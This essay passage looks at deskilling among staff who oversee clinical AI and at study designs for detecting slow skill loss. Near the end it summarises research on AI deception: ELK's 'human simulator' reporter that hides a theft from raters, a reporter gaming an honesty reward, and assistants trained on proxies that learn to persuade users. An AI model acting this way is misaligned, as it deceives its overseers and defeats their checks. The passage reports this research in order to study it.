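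In the early months, Ehsan and colleagues noticed small changes that they call *asymptomatic effects*, because measures of speed and quality don't pick them up. One dosimetrist, who had normally made three or four candidate plans by hand, now often stopped after one or two because RadPlan's looked good enough. A physicist found that even the AI's imperfect suggestions had started to look right to him. A senior oncologist who used to sense at once when something was off in a complex plan now did so less often, and said his intuition was "rusting."

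One administrator asked, "If everything looks good, what exactly is the problem?" The question was fair, because a dosimetrist who makes two candidate plans instead of four may just have stopped doing unnecessary work. It would be a problem if she could no longer make the other two, or wouldn't notice if RadPlan's plan were bad. The administrator couldn't learn either of these things from the hospital's figures on speed and plan quality.

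About halfway through the year, staff began to describe what Ehsan and colleagues call *chronic harms*, lasting losses of skill and confidence. By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower at planning by hand. One said she would struggle to keep up with her caseload without RadPlan. A physicist sometimes doubted himself when he disagreed with it. In one workshop, the researchers asked a couple of dosimetrists to make a plan from scratch. They managed, but it took longer than it used to and felt uncomfortable.

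One senior oncologist ignored RadPlan's plan for a patient with unusual anatomy, but less experienced staff sometimes trusted its plans even in complex cases. Some of them may never have become good at planning by hand, a problem that *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (2026) calls *never-skilling*.

### How far to trust what the staff said

The think-aloud sessions are probably the best evidence in the study, because the researchers saw the dosimetrist stop early instead of relying on her memory. The interviews show that some experts at this hospital believed they were losing skill. They also give a good idea of which skills and why, so anyone who wanted to measure any loss would know which skills to test.

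Interviews can't establish how large the loss was, or whether RadPlan caused it. Ehsan and colleagues report no timed test from before RadPlan arrived, so nobody can say how much slower the dosimetrists had become. The study also had no comparison group, and staff at a hospital without the tool might have complained of dull instincts too. The interviewers asked people how sharp their intuition felt and probed for early signs of decline, which may have encouraged the staff to find some. Partway through the year, the researchers added a feature to reduce over-reliance on RadPlan, so the later interviews don't describe the effects of the original tool alone. Some quotations are hard to attribute because the paper describes a speaker as an oncologist but gives them a physicist's code.

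People can also be badly wrong about how AI affects their own work. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) cites a study by the AI nonprofit METR in which programmers with AI tools took 19% longer on their tasks but believed they had been 20% faster. The radiotherapy staff could have misjudged AI's effect in either direction. Many of them thought AI had come to replace them, and people who feel threatened by a tool may be quick to blame it for an ordinary lapse.

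On the other hand, staff may have lost skill without noticing. Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024), in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, explain how this could happen. Someone who gives up a task knows they are out of practice, but a radiologist with an AI assistant still reads scans every day and gets good results, so she has little reason to suspect she is doing less of the thinking. If that is right, interviews will miss the people whose skills have declined most without their realising it.

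Macnamara and colleagues offer this as a theory. In 2024 they knew of no research on how AI assistants affect their users' skills, and direct measurements are still rare in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish study of endoscopists.

### When the lost skill is the one that checks the AI

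A driver who has forgotten how to read a map can still tell when her satnav has brought her to the wrong town. A dosimetrist who has forgotten how to make a good plan may also have trouble recognising a bad one, because she needs much the same knowledge for both. In her case the harm weakens the ability that people rely on to detect it, and this can lead to a loop:

1. RadPlan usually produces good plans, so staff make fewer of their own.
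2. With less practice, they get worse at judging plans.
3. They overlook more of RadPlan's mistakes and approve more of its plans unchanged.
4. The hospital records fewer mistakes, so RadPlan looks more reliable.
5. Staff and managers trust it more, and staff practise even less.

Suppose RadPlan makes a serious mistake in 20 of every 1,000 plans, and staff catch 90% of these mistakes. The hospital's log shows 18 mistakes, and the other two reach patients. A year later, the manufacturer has halved the number of mistakes to 10, but staff now catch only 40%. The log shows four mistakes, and the other six reach patients. RadPlan has become twice as reliable, but three times as many mistakes reach patients. Someone who read only the log would think RadPlan had become more than four times as reliable.

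Ehsan and colleagues saw staff make fewer plans themselves, and the staff said their own judgement was getting worse. One participant said his team had found 23 breaches of dose limits in a month that the AI had missed. But nobody knows how many breaches the team overlooked, or whether staff caught fewer as they lost practice, so the loop as a whole remains a hypothesis. The loop is less of a worry where mistakes come to light anyway, as when a customer disputes a total from the insurance analyst's query.

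Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) warn in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that training on user feedback could reinforce the problem. If users approve mistakes they would once have caught, their feedback will reward those mistakes. The radiotherapy staff wanted RadPlan to learn from the times they overruled it, which would help only as long as their reasons were good. Passi also co-wrote the radiotherapy study, so the two papers don't independently support each other.

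The loop can occur even when nobody is careless. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organisation whose staff look for errors with the help of an automated checker. The organisation foresees that skills fade and decides how much practice to pay for. The better the checker, the less extra human skill adds while the checker is working, so the organisation pays for less practice. The table gives the share of errors that the staff and checker detect in an illustration with invented numbers.

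| | Less informative checker | More informative checker |
|---|---|---|
| While the checker works | 86.8% | 99.3% |
| When it first fails | 75.0% | 21.5% |

Once the checker has failed, the organisation starts retraining, and within ten periods the gap between the two cases shrinks to 6 points. But retraining protects no one until it takes effect. In another example, new training takes four periods to take effect and staff lose 10% of their skill each period. To have enough skill during that wait, the organisation must start with about 37% more than it needs, since $1/0.9^3 \approx 1.37$.

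### What Bainbridge saw in 1983

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. A designer automates a process because operators are unreliable, then expects the operator to take over when the automation fails. By then the operator is out of practice, and he needs more skill than usual because something has gone wrong with the process.

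The operator must also check that the automation is working, even though the company installed it because it does the job better than he can. If a computer makes the decisions because human judgement isn't good enough, the operator has no sound basis for deciding which ones to accept. Bainbridge calls this an impossible task. She adds that operators won't closely watch a system that has worked acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. They can presumably approve a treatment plan in the same way.

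She also reports a concern that the automated systems of her day relied on people who had learned to run the process by hand, and that later operators wouldn't have those skills. The same may be true of RadPlan. Many of the people who checked its plans had years of experience before it arrived, so a good first year is weak evidence of how well their successors will check the plans.

Radiotherapy staff can study a plan before anyone treats the patient. This gives them one advantage over the operator of a fast-moving plant, who may have only seconds to act.

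Bainbridge suggests that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they so rarely have to step in. Some regulators already require regular practice. Gan and Gan report that an operator of an American nuclear reactor must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every three months to keep an active licence. An airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days.

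A rule like this can still miss the skill that matters most. Macnamara and colleagues describe a study in which Casner and others tested pilots who had learned to fly by hand but had relied on automation for most of their careers. Their manual control was rusty but largely intact, but they had become much worse at keeping track of where the plane was, remembering what came next and recognising instrument failures. Counting landings won't necessarily maintain those abilities.

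### Coffee bets and weekly plans by hand

A few of the radiotherapy staff found their own ways to keep in practice. One person made at least one plan a week without RadPlan. One oncologist spent a weekly session marking outlines by hand, and recorded it as quality assurance for the AI. Another treated three instant approvals in a row as a signal to do a review with the AI off. A physicist ran a weekly contest, with a coffee for the winner, in which colleagues predicted RadPlan's output before running it.

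Ehsan and colleagues added a feature that showed who had changed a plan, when and why. Staff said that seeing colleagues overrule RadPlan made them question their own quick approvals. The researchers didn't test whether the feature or any of the staff's own habits preserved skill.

The coffee bet is useful because people have to commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Mitchell and colleagues point out that people are more likely to agree with an AI if they see its decision before forming their own. But the prize goes to whoever predicts RadPlan best, so players are rewarded for matching its mistakes. It might be better to have them bet on which plan a respected colleague would choose.

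Practising by hand need not take much time. Suppose a dosimetrist makes 20 plans a week and RadPlan cuts the time for each by 15%. Her week's plans then take as long as 17 did before. If she makes one of them by hand, they take as long as 17.15, less than 1% more. When someone argued in a workshop for time to practise by hand, an administrator wished him luck selling that "when we're 15% faster". Most staff took no such precautions.

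### A minimum for overseers

Hospitals would lose much of the benefit of AI if they made staff keep up every skill they had before. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centric AI Requires a Minimum Viable Level of Human Understanding*, propose a less demanding standard called the *Cognitive Integrity Threshold*. This is the least that a person in a given role must understand about a task to oversee an AI that helps with it. The overseer must be able to:

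- find contradictions and unsupported steps in an output that looks plausible;
- reconstruct the reasoning when the AI fails or misleads;
- recognise when evidence is missing or a case is too uncertain, and stop or ask for help.

Being good at one of these skills doesn't make up for lacking another. A dosimetrist who spots every excessive dose would still not be an adequate checker if she couldn't tell when a patient's anatomy was too unusual for the tool.

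By this standard, a programmer doesn't need to remember a language's exact syntax but must be able to work out how a program could fail. Under the stricter test in the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026), the overseer must still be able to do the job without the AI.

In medicine the two tests are harder to tell apart. Lin and colleagues don't require doctors to diagnose patients without AI, but they would check whether doctors can work through the possible diagnoses unaided, which is a large part of diagnosis. They also believe that oversight often collapses at a threshold instead of weakening steadily, but they haven't measured such a threshold in any profession. A steady decline would also be harmful. In the example of the 1,000 plans, staff who catch 40% of the ten mistakes let through six, compared with four if they catch 60%.

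The proposal is still useful without a number, because a hospital that adopted it would have to state what its overseers must be able to do, which the law doesn't specify. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues explain in *Challenges of Human Oversight* that the EU's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Gan and Gan note that the Act doesn't specify how to maintain that competence once AI does the routine work.

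If an institution can't keep its overseers above the threshold, Lin and colleagues recommend that it redesign the system, change the person's role or give the responsibility to someone else. That would at least stop a hospital from blaming a dosimetrist for mistakes she had no realistic chance of catching.

### Why not let the skill go?

A critic could accept everything the staff reported but deny that it was a harm. Many people who use calculators have become slow at long division, and few mind. If RadPlan is always available and makes better plans than people do, nobody needs to plan by hand, and time spent keeping up the skill would be better spent on patients. Macnamara and colleagues concede that losing a skill may matter little where AI performs almost perfectly. In Gan and Gan's model, a better checker can lower the organisation's expected costs even though staff cope worse when the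 checker fails.

The obvious reply is that tools break down, but this is weaker than it looks. With the figures in the table, and ignoring any retraining, the more informative checker leads to more detected errors overall unless it is out of action for more than a share $x$ of the time, where

$$99.3(1-x) + 21.5x = 86.8(1-x) + 75.0x,$$

which gives $x \approx 0.19$. Few hospitals would keep a tool that failed nearly one day in five. The average does hide the fact that most of the missed errors would come in the same few bad days. But how much this matters depends on whether the work can wait. Bainbridge points out that if a process is simple and cheap to shut down, it can shut down automatically. An aircraft in flight has to keep going, and some patients may not be able to wait for their treatment either.

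A better reply is that the comparison with calculators fails for unfamiliar cases. A calculator is as good at unusual sums as at common ones, but RadPlan's data left out circumstances that affect treatment, such as the limits on a foreign patient's visa. Macnamara and colleagues give new viruses and unique injuries as other examples. Handling such cases might keep a senior oncologist who sees many of them in practice, but a junior dosimetrist who has seldom planned an ordinary case by hand is poorly prepared for a difficult one.

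Someone also has to judge whether the tool is right. Even people who use calculators need a little arithmetic, since a rough idea of the answer helps them notice when they have mistyped a number. Checking less reliable tools takes much more skill. Morey and colleagues had 450 nursing students and a dozen nurses assess ten intensive-care cases with and without AI predictions. Participants did 53–67% better with the AI when its predictions were most accurate, and 96–120% worse when they were most misleading. Some of the misleading predictions concerned cases that participants handled easily without AI. They had the skill but followed the AI anyway, so keeping people in practice won't by itself make them good checkers.

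If a hospital used a second AI to do the checking, as the critic might suggest, it might need fewer people who can judge a plan, but it would still need some. Using a second AI would be more honest than paying somebody to press the approve button if a person can't improve on the tool's plans. But someone must first establish that both systems are good enough, and recheck this as the software and the patients change.

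It also matters what the staff would choose if they knew what they were losing. Someone who starts using a calculator has a fair idea of what she is giving up, but RadPlan came with the job, and only some of its users noticed a change. Several of those who did feared becoming "button-pushers", and one said they wanted to remain a true expert. The staff lose something even if no patient suffers. That doesn't settle what the hospital should do, because a patient might reasonably care more about getting the better plan, but it gives staff a good claim to be told about the risk, and perhaps to practise during working hours.

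The objection is right about long division and remembering syntax, and it may be right about the small adjustments a dosimetrist makes to improve a decent plan slightly. If a tool does these things reliably and people can check the results in some other way, most would knowingly give up the skill. The objection doesn't hold for the skills people need to check the work. Whoever approves a plan has to know what a good one looks like for that patient and recognise when a case is beyond the tool, and the analyst has to be able to spot a faulty join if she is the one who checks the queries.

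It is much less clear whether people can keep that judgement while doing little of the work themselves. Lin and colleagues think an overseer can manage without full manual skill. Bainbridge thought that people develop knowledge of a process only by using that knowledge and seeing the results. The pilots Casner studied are a reason to agree with her, because they could still fly by hand fairly well but often couldn't keep track of where the plane was.

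## How a slow loss of capacity could be detected

The radiotherapy study lacked an early test of skill and a comparison group. The insurance firm could avoid both problems by planning a study before it gives its analysts the assistant.

1. Name the capacity. "Skill with databases" is too vague to test. The firm might choose the ability to find a faulty join, since analysts need it to check the assistant's queries. It should also decide how large a loss would matter.
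2. Measure that ability before anyone has the assistant.
3. Draw lots to decide who gets the assistant, so that the keenest analysts don't all end up in one group.
4. Keep a holdout group off the assistant for the whole study, even if everyone else likes it.
5. Give both groups an unaided test every few months, with new problems of equal difficulty.
6. Continue for long enough for a slow loss to show.

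Suppose both groups start with an average score of 80. After a year, the analysts with the assistant score 74 and the holdout group, which has kept practising, scores 83. A comparison with the starting scores alone would show a loss of 6 points, but the analysts would have scored 9 points higher without the assistant.

Adjusting for starting scores also reduces the number of analysts the firm needs to test. If starting scores correlate with later scores at 0.7, the adjustment removes about half of the variance in later scores ($0.7^2 = 0.49$), so about half as many analysts are enough.

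A scheduled test may miss a decline in attention like the one suspected in Poland, so the firm could also switch the assistant off on some ordinary days and check the queries afterwards. It could then take the assistant away from everyone for a month and test again to see whether any loss lasts.

### How Google measured a habit that users learn slowly

Google used a similar design to study its search advertisements. When a page shows more ads, people may click on more of them that week, and Google earns more. But people who keep seeing poor ads learn to ignore ads in general, which Google's researchers call *ads blindness*. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) points out that the effect during an experiment doesn't always predict the effect after users have changed their behaviour.

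Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* why running an experiment for longer isn't enough to measure a slow change in users. Suppose one group sees a page with extra ads for three months and another sees the usual page. The groups' clicks will differ both because the pages differ and because the first group has learned to ignore ads. The effect of the page is usually much larger than the effect of learning, and it shifts with the season and with other changes to Google's systems. The researchers found it basically impossible to separate the two effects by statistical modelling.

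After the treatment ended, the researchers showed both groups the same page, so any remaining difference in clicks had to come from what the users had seen before. With invented numbers, the group shown extra ads might click 12 times per 100 searches during the experiment, compared with 10 in the other group. If it then clicked only 9.5 times on the usual page while the other group still clicked 10 times, the extra ads would have made its users 5% less willing to click, although the experiment had seemed to increase clicks by a fifth. The researchers also compared the groups on identical pages before the experiment to check that they started out alike.

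This method produces no result until the experiment is over. To follow the change as it happened, Hohnhold and colleagues showed the new page to a fresh random sample of ordinary users each day, for that day only. These users saw the same page as the long-term group but had not had weeks to get used to it.

For ten changes to the number and ranking of ads, users' willingness to click shifted quickly at first and then levelled off. If half of such a shift takes 30 days, a one-week experiment will measure only 15% of it, and a three-month experiment will measure 88%.

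The main cause was the quality of the ads people had seen or clicked on, including the pages the ads led to. The researchers used this to build a model that predicts long-term effects from short-term measurements. In 2011 Google changed the formula that decides which ads appear, giving more weight to whether users were satisfied after clicking. Over two years it also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half, which the researchers say was good for users and the business.

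These are Google's accounts of its own work, and its method may miss people who delete their cookies, the browser files it used to tell users apart. But Hohnhold and colleagues reply that such a flaw would not explain why ad quality predicts the results so reliably. Other companies also use the approach. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) reports that Microsoft detects learned changes in many experiments this way. The paper also offers a simpler alternative, which seasonal changes can distort more easily.

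Switching the assistant off for both groups of analysts would serve the same purpose as showing both groups of users the same page. Google's task was easier, however, because it could record clicks automatically, whereas the firm has to interrupt analysts' work to test them. Google also had a commercial reason to find the problem, since it earns nothing from users who ignore ads, but a company that sells an assistant may earn more from users who can no longer manage without it.

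Google's experiments compared more ads with fewer, so they couldn't measure what a lifetime of seeing ads had done to both groups. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis describes how platforms such as Facebook run thousands of experiments and keep a holdout group that gets none of the changes, which lets them measure the combined effect over a long period. An AI company could similarly keep a few users on an old version to measure the effect of its updates, though this wouldn't measure the effect of having an assistant at all.

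### How many people and how long

A study that is too small will often miss a real loss. Let $p_1$ be the share of successes without the loss and $p_2$ the share with it. For endoscopists, these would be adenoma detection rates. The number of examinations needed in each group is roughly

$$n = \frac{7.84\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

This gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the loss, and a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no loss. The 7.84 is $(1.96 + 0.84)^2$, where 1.96 comes from the 5% and 0.84 from the 80%.

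| Fall in the detection rate | Examinations per group |
|---|---|
| 28.4% to 22.4%, as in Poland | 820 |
| 28.4% to 25.4% | 3,400 |
| 28.4% to 27.4% | 31,500 |
| 6 points, but only for one doctor in 50 | 2.2 million |

Halving the loss roughly quadruples the number of examinations needed to detect it. The Polish study was slightly smaller than the size given in the first row, and had about a three in four chance of detecting a fall as large as the one it found. It would probably have missed a fall of two points. The last row shows how many more examinations are needed when the harm is concentrated in some doctors but the study averages over all of them. If researchers knew which doctors were at risk and studied only them, they would again need about 820 examinations per group.

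These figures assume that every examination is independent, but examinations by the same doctor tend to have similar results. If each doctor does $m$ examinations and $\rho$ measures how similar their results are, the number of examinations needed is multiplied by $1 + (m-1)\rho$. With 40 examinations per doctor and $\rho = 0.02$, this factor is 1.78, which raises 820 to about 1,460 and 31,500 to about 56,000. At this value of $\rho$, one doctor can never provide more information than 50 independent examinations, however many they do, so detecting a one-point fall would take at least 630 doctors in each group. Comparing each doctor with their own earlier results would reduce this number, because it removes lasting differences between doctors.

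A longer study can also make up for having fewer people. If the detection rate falls by one percentage point in two months and six in a year, a study needs about 31,500 examinations per group to detect the fall after two months, but only about 820 after a year. However, more people will drop out of a longer study. If the analysts who struggle most without the assistant leave the holdout group, those who remain will be more skilled on average than the original group, and the study will exaggerate the harm.

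Large AI companies have enough users to fill two groups of 31,500, which together would have been about one in 8,000 of the people using ChatGPT each week in April 2025. It would be much harder to get those users to take an honest, unaided test several times in a skill they care about.

### Harms that nobody has named

These methods work only if somebody has thought to test the right skill. The doctors who examined drivers in 1926 would have learned nothing about children's intelligence by examining ten times as many.

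The firm could widen the search by measuring many outcomes. It could test analysts on forty things, including memory for the company's data, patience with hard problems and willingness to question a colleague. If the assistant had no effect on any of them and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 87% at the usual 5% level. Dividing the 5% by 40 for each test keeps the overall risk of a false alarm below 5%, and requires only about twice as many people as a single test. The firm could also use the first round to identify possible effects, then check them in a second round with new people.

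A very general measure may detect a harm even if nobody has identified the cause. For well-being, *Position* suggests established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale. But these would miss the analyst's loss if she were content. Unannounced days without the assistant might work better, because they would test every skill the job requires, including ones nobody had listed. If month-end reports were late on those days, someone could then find out why.

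Experts' unease can also suggest where to look. Some of OpenAI's testers felt the April 2025 update was slightly off, and a senior oncologist felt his intuition was getting rusty. Such feelings are weak evidence of harm, since people are often uneasy about things just because they are new. But a company could ask the expert for a prediction that might turn out wrong, such as "after three months, users will accept more answers without reading them", and test it.

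Complaints in users' own words serve a similar purpose. In a text box, users can explain that they didn't know what to do when the service failed, which they can't do with a thumbs-down. Chalkidis and Søgaard point out that detecting harm to people's thinking may require following one or more whole conversations, which is more complicated than checking one reply for abuse. One clear complaint is enough reason to add a test for a problem, but the number of complaints won't show how common the problem is, because people who haven't noticed it don't complain.

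### Asking the AI what its advice will do

Asking the AI might be a simpler way to detect a loss of capacity. In Wentworth's example, the owner of the garage fusion generator would have learned about the bomb if he had asked. But training on human approval can make the AI's answer unreliable, for a reason given by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies how to make AI safe.

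*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) imagines an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what the vault's camera would show under each possible plan, and people choose a plan whose predicted video looks good. Some plans are too complicated for people to understand, and one of them might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake while the video still looked perfect. The AI must have taken the swap into account to predict the video correctly. This information is *latent knowledge*, which the AI has worked out but doesn't reveal in its normal output.

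People could train an extra part of the AI, which Christiano and colleagues call the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They would train it on cases simple enough for them to know the answer, and hope that it stays honest in harder ones. Training could produce either of two reporters:

- A *direct translator* takes what the AI has worked out and puts it into human terms.
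- A *human simulator* works out what a person watching the video would believe, and gives that as the answer.

When people understand what happened, both reporters give the same answers and so get the same score. When a theft fools the people watching, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe. If raters make mistakes during training, the human simulator scores higher because it repeats those mistakes.

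Better training data doesn't clearly solve the problem. Suppose someone stages a fake theft and labels the video truthfully, so that a reporter that copies an ordinary viewer gets it wrong. Training could then produce a reporter that simulates a much more careful viewer. That reporter would pass this test but still fail when the AI used a trick no human could understand.

Other proposals reward a reporter whose answers depend more on the AI's internal state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe how a dishonest reporter could earn this reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the many stories that fit the video.

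ARC rejects any method for which it can imagine a plausible failure, however unlikely. Its argument therefore shows that a good score doesn't prove honesty, but it doesn't show that real training usually produces human simulators.

Suppose the analyst asks her assistant whether she will be worse at writing queries after using it for a year. Its raters could not have known the true answer, so they would have approved of a reply that seemed right to them. If they believed that people learn by reading good queries, the assistant might tell her that she will improve. If they had read about deskilling, it might warn her. Its warnings would then cover only the harms that people already suspect.

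The assistant may also have no hidden knowledge to reveal. The AI in the vault has to work out what happens to the diamond to predict the video, but an assistant can write excellent queries without predicting how well the analyst will write them next year. An honest assistant might therefore have to say that it doesn't know whether the analyst's skill will decline.

Christiano and colleagues exclude most slow harms from the problem they try to solve, which concerns plain facts such as where the diamond is. They imagine people who move to a slightly different atmosphere and lose their ability to reason so slowly that an outside observer can't tell anything is wrong. To detect manipulation, they would compare many possible futures that look equally good today, and distrust one in which people reach unusual conclusions. This fails in the atmosphere example because most atmospheres would damage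 people's reasoning, so the healthy future would look unusual. The comparison could fail in the same way if every available assistant eroded the same skill. Christiano and colleagues suggest keeping people close to the conditions they are adapted to, and making changes slowly.

Later research gives some reason for optimism about getting honest answers from models. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites evidence that models can often estimate whether their own answers are right, and that researchers can find information related to the truth in a model's internal activity. It proposes training a model on judgements labelled by quality, then asking for the answer that an ideal judge would approve. But no training example comes from an ideal judge, so the method depends on the model extrapolating correctly from lower-quality judgements.

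*Split Personality Training* (2026) gives a model a second, honest persona that reviews the main persona's output. In a few manual tests, this second persona described a model's political bias, and it revealed hidden information even when the questions were very general. Such a persona might report that an answer was flattering, but to warn the analyst that she was losing skill, it would also need information about how the answers affected her.

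*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) shows that, under certain circumstances, developers can give an AI an incentive to answer honestly by providing correct feedback during training. For questions about whether people have lost skills, that feedback would have to come from long studies that test people without AI help, so asking the AI can't replace those studies.

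AI can help people plan tests for a slow loss of capacity. A firm could ask several models what its analysts might get worse at and how to test for it. A wrong suggestion would lead to one unnecessary test, while a good one might be something nobody at the firm had considered.

### Training for long-term benefit

A company that could measure long-term effects might also train its models to improve them. *Position* argues that companies should offer at least one optional mode that they train and test for users' long-term well-being. It focuses mainly on personal advice and accepts immediate preference as a reasonable target for tasks such as coding. The analyst's case casts doubt on that exception, because her queries are code. Denton and colleagues want training to account for lasting effects more broadly, including effects on thinking and learning.

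Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest training assistants to give *critical AI feedback*, which would sometimes get users to think about the task instead of simply answering. To demonstrate this, they asked a DeepSeek model for a recipe. By default it wrote a long answer, but with different instructions it asked the user questions that would help decide what to cook. This shows that developers can easily change what an assistant does, but not that the change preserves anyone's skill.

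The main technical difficulty is working out which replies deserve the credit or blame for a result that comes months later. Suppose one kind of reply lowers a user's score on a later test by 0.01 points, and scores vary between people with a standard deviation of 10 points. If each person gets only one such reply, detecting its effect takes

$$n = 2 \times 7.84 \times \left(\frac{10}{0.01}\right)^2 \approx 15.7 \text{ million}$$

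people in each group. If people in one group get that kind of reply in 500 sessions, and the losses add up to 5 points, 63 people per group are enough. It is therefore much easier to compare two consistent ways of helping than to judge single replies. But each comparison takes months and yields one result, while Liang and colleagues trained each of their small shop chatbots on 10,000 comparisons.

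*Position* describes three ways to get a usable training signal. The easiest is to score each reply for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as encouraging the user to consider another person's view, though someone would first have to check that these features lead to better outcomes. Developers could also train a second model to predict the outcome from part of a conversation, and use its predictions as rewards. The method that takes the most work is to follow up with people and train directly on which conversations ended in less regret or more clarity. Like the hindsight feedback in Liang and colleagues' experiments, following up helps only with outcomes that people can see by the time they are asked.

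Someone also has to choose which capacities to protect. The analyst may want to keep her skill, while her employer wants the report by noon. *Position* would let users choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge that does the task, a collaborator that thinks along with them, or a coach that challenges them, and they could overrule it at any time. This answers the charge of paternalism well, but it protects only those who choose the coach. A trainee under pressure might have a good reason each day to choose the concierge, and do so for a year.

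Letting users choose also makes it harder to find out whether the coach works, because people who choose it are probably already keener to learn. A company could deal with this by inviting a random half of its users to try the coach and comparing everyone it invited with everyone it didn't.

Once a company trains on a new measure, that measure becomes a proxy too. Denton and colleagues describe this happening in systems that recommend content. Companies realised that clicks were a poor guide to what users wanted and began to optimise for "long-term value". In practice, they mostly measured it by whether people kept using the platform, which can reward addiction. Similarly, an assistant trained to reduce regret could learn to persuade people that things had turned out well, and one trained to ask thoughtful questions could learn to ask pointless ones.

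Revising the proxy as it fails would help, as would keeping some unaided tests out of training. If scores rise on the tests used in training but stay level on a different, unseen test of the same skill, the assistant has probably learned to coach people for the tests used in training.

Retraining the model may not always be necessary. *Position* considers whether companies could solve the problem through product design alone, and replies that a model trained for approval will keep working against the design. The hint-giving tutor in the Turkish school is some evidence against that reply. It avoided most of the harm without retraining the model, though its students had no other chatbot to turn to.

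### Lost comparison groups, new versions and withheld help

A holdout group is useful only if its members stay off AI. Suppose a share $c$ of them use an assistant anyway and lose as much skill as people outside the group. The difference between the groups then shrinks to $1-c$ times its true size, and the study needs roughly $1/(1-c)^2$ times as many people to detect it. At 35%, the rate of forbidden AI use in one of Shen and Tamkin's early trials, it needs 2.4 times as many. At 80% it needs 25 times as many, and if the whole holdout group uses AI, no sample is large enough. Researchers might then find no difference and conclude that there was no harm, as with Kehoe's lead workers.

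The firm can prepare for this by testing its analysts now, while some still work alone. If it plans to give everyone the assistant, it could do so office by office in random order and compare the offices that have it with those still waiting. That comparison ends when the last office gets the assistant, which may be too soon for a slow loss to show. After that, the firm could ask a random group of analysts to work without the assistant one day a week and see whether they keep more of their skill than the rest. This would measure the benefit of extra practice, but not the full effect of the assistant.

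New versions can also make a long study out of date before it finishes. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model less than four months after the April 2025 update, so a year-long study of that update would have finished long after most people had stopped using it. Denton and colleagues observe that evidence on long-term effects usually arrives after developers have built the model and rarely influences the next one.

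Researchers can partly avoid this by studying habits that carry over from one version to the next. For example, a study of whether an assistant should ask for the user's own attempt before it helps would still be useful when the next model arrives. Researchers could also, as Google did, use a few long studies to find short-term signs that predict the long-term result. For the analyst, one sign might be how often she corrects a query before running it. If that predicted her unaided score a year later, the firm could check it within weeks of every update.

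This shortcut has limits. Each of Google's long studies gave the researchers only one data point for their model, and they found changes to the page's look much harder to predict than changes to the ads. A sign that works for one assistant could fail for a new one that people use differently. *Position* recommends repeating the same evaluations after every major update, which would at least reveal sudden changes in the assistant's behavior.

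Following people for months also raises privacy questions, since a company would have to ask what happened in their lives after they closed the chat. *Position* would make these follow-ups voluntary and keep data collection to a minimum. That is fair to users, but people who volunteer and keep answering may differ from those who don't.

The most serious objection to a holdout group is that its members go without something useful. Based on the gain of 4.9 percentage points at the veterans' hospitals, doctors examining 820 patients without the device would find no adenomas in about 40 patients who would have had at least one found with it. With 31,500 patients, the number would be about 1,500, which a hospital couldn't easily justify to learn whether its doctors' detection rate had fallen by one percentage point.

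Testing an analyst without AI slows the work for an afternoon, which the firm can accept. Testing a doctor without it may put patients at risk. A hospital could reduce that risk by having the doctor inspect each section of the bowel unaided, record what she finds, and then switch the device on and look again. This would measure her unaided skill while still giving the patient the protection of the device. The examination takes longer, and a doctor who knows that a second look is coming may be less careful on the first, so the hospital would still need some ordinary examinations with the device off to measure how much less careful she is.
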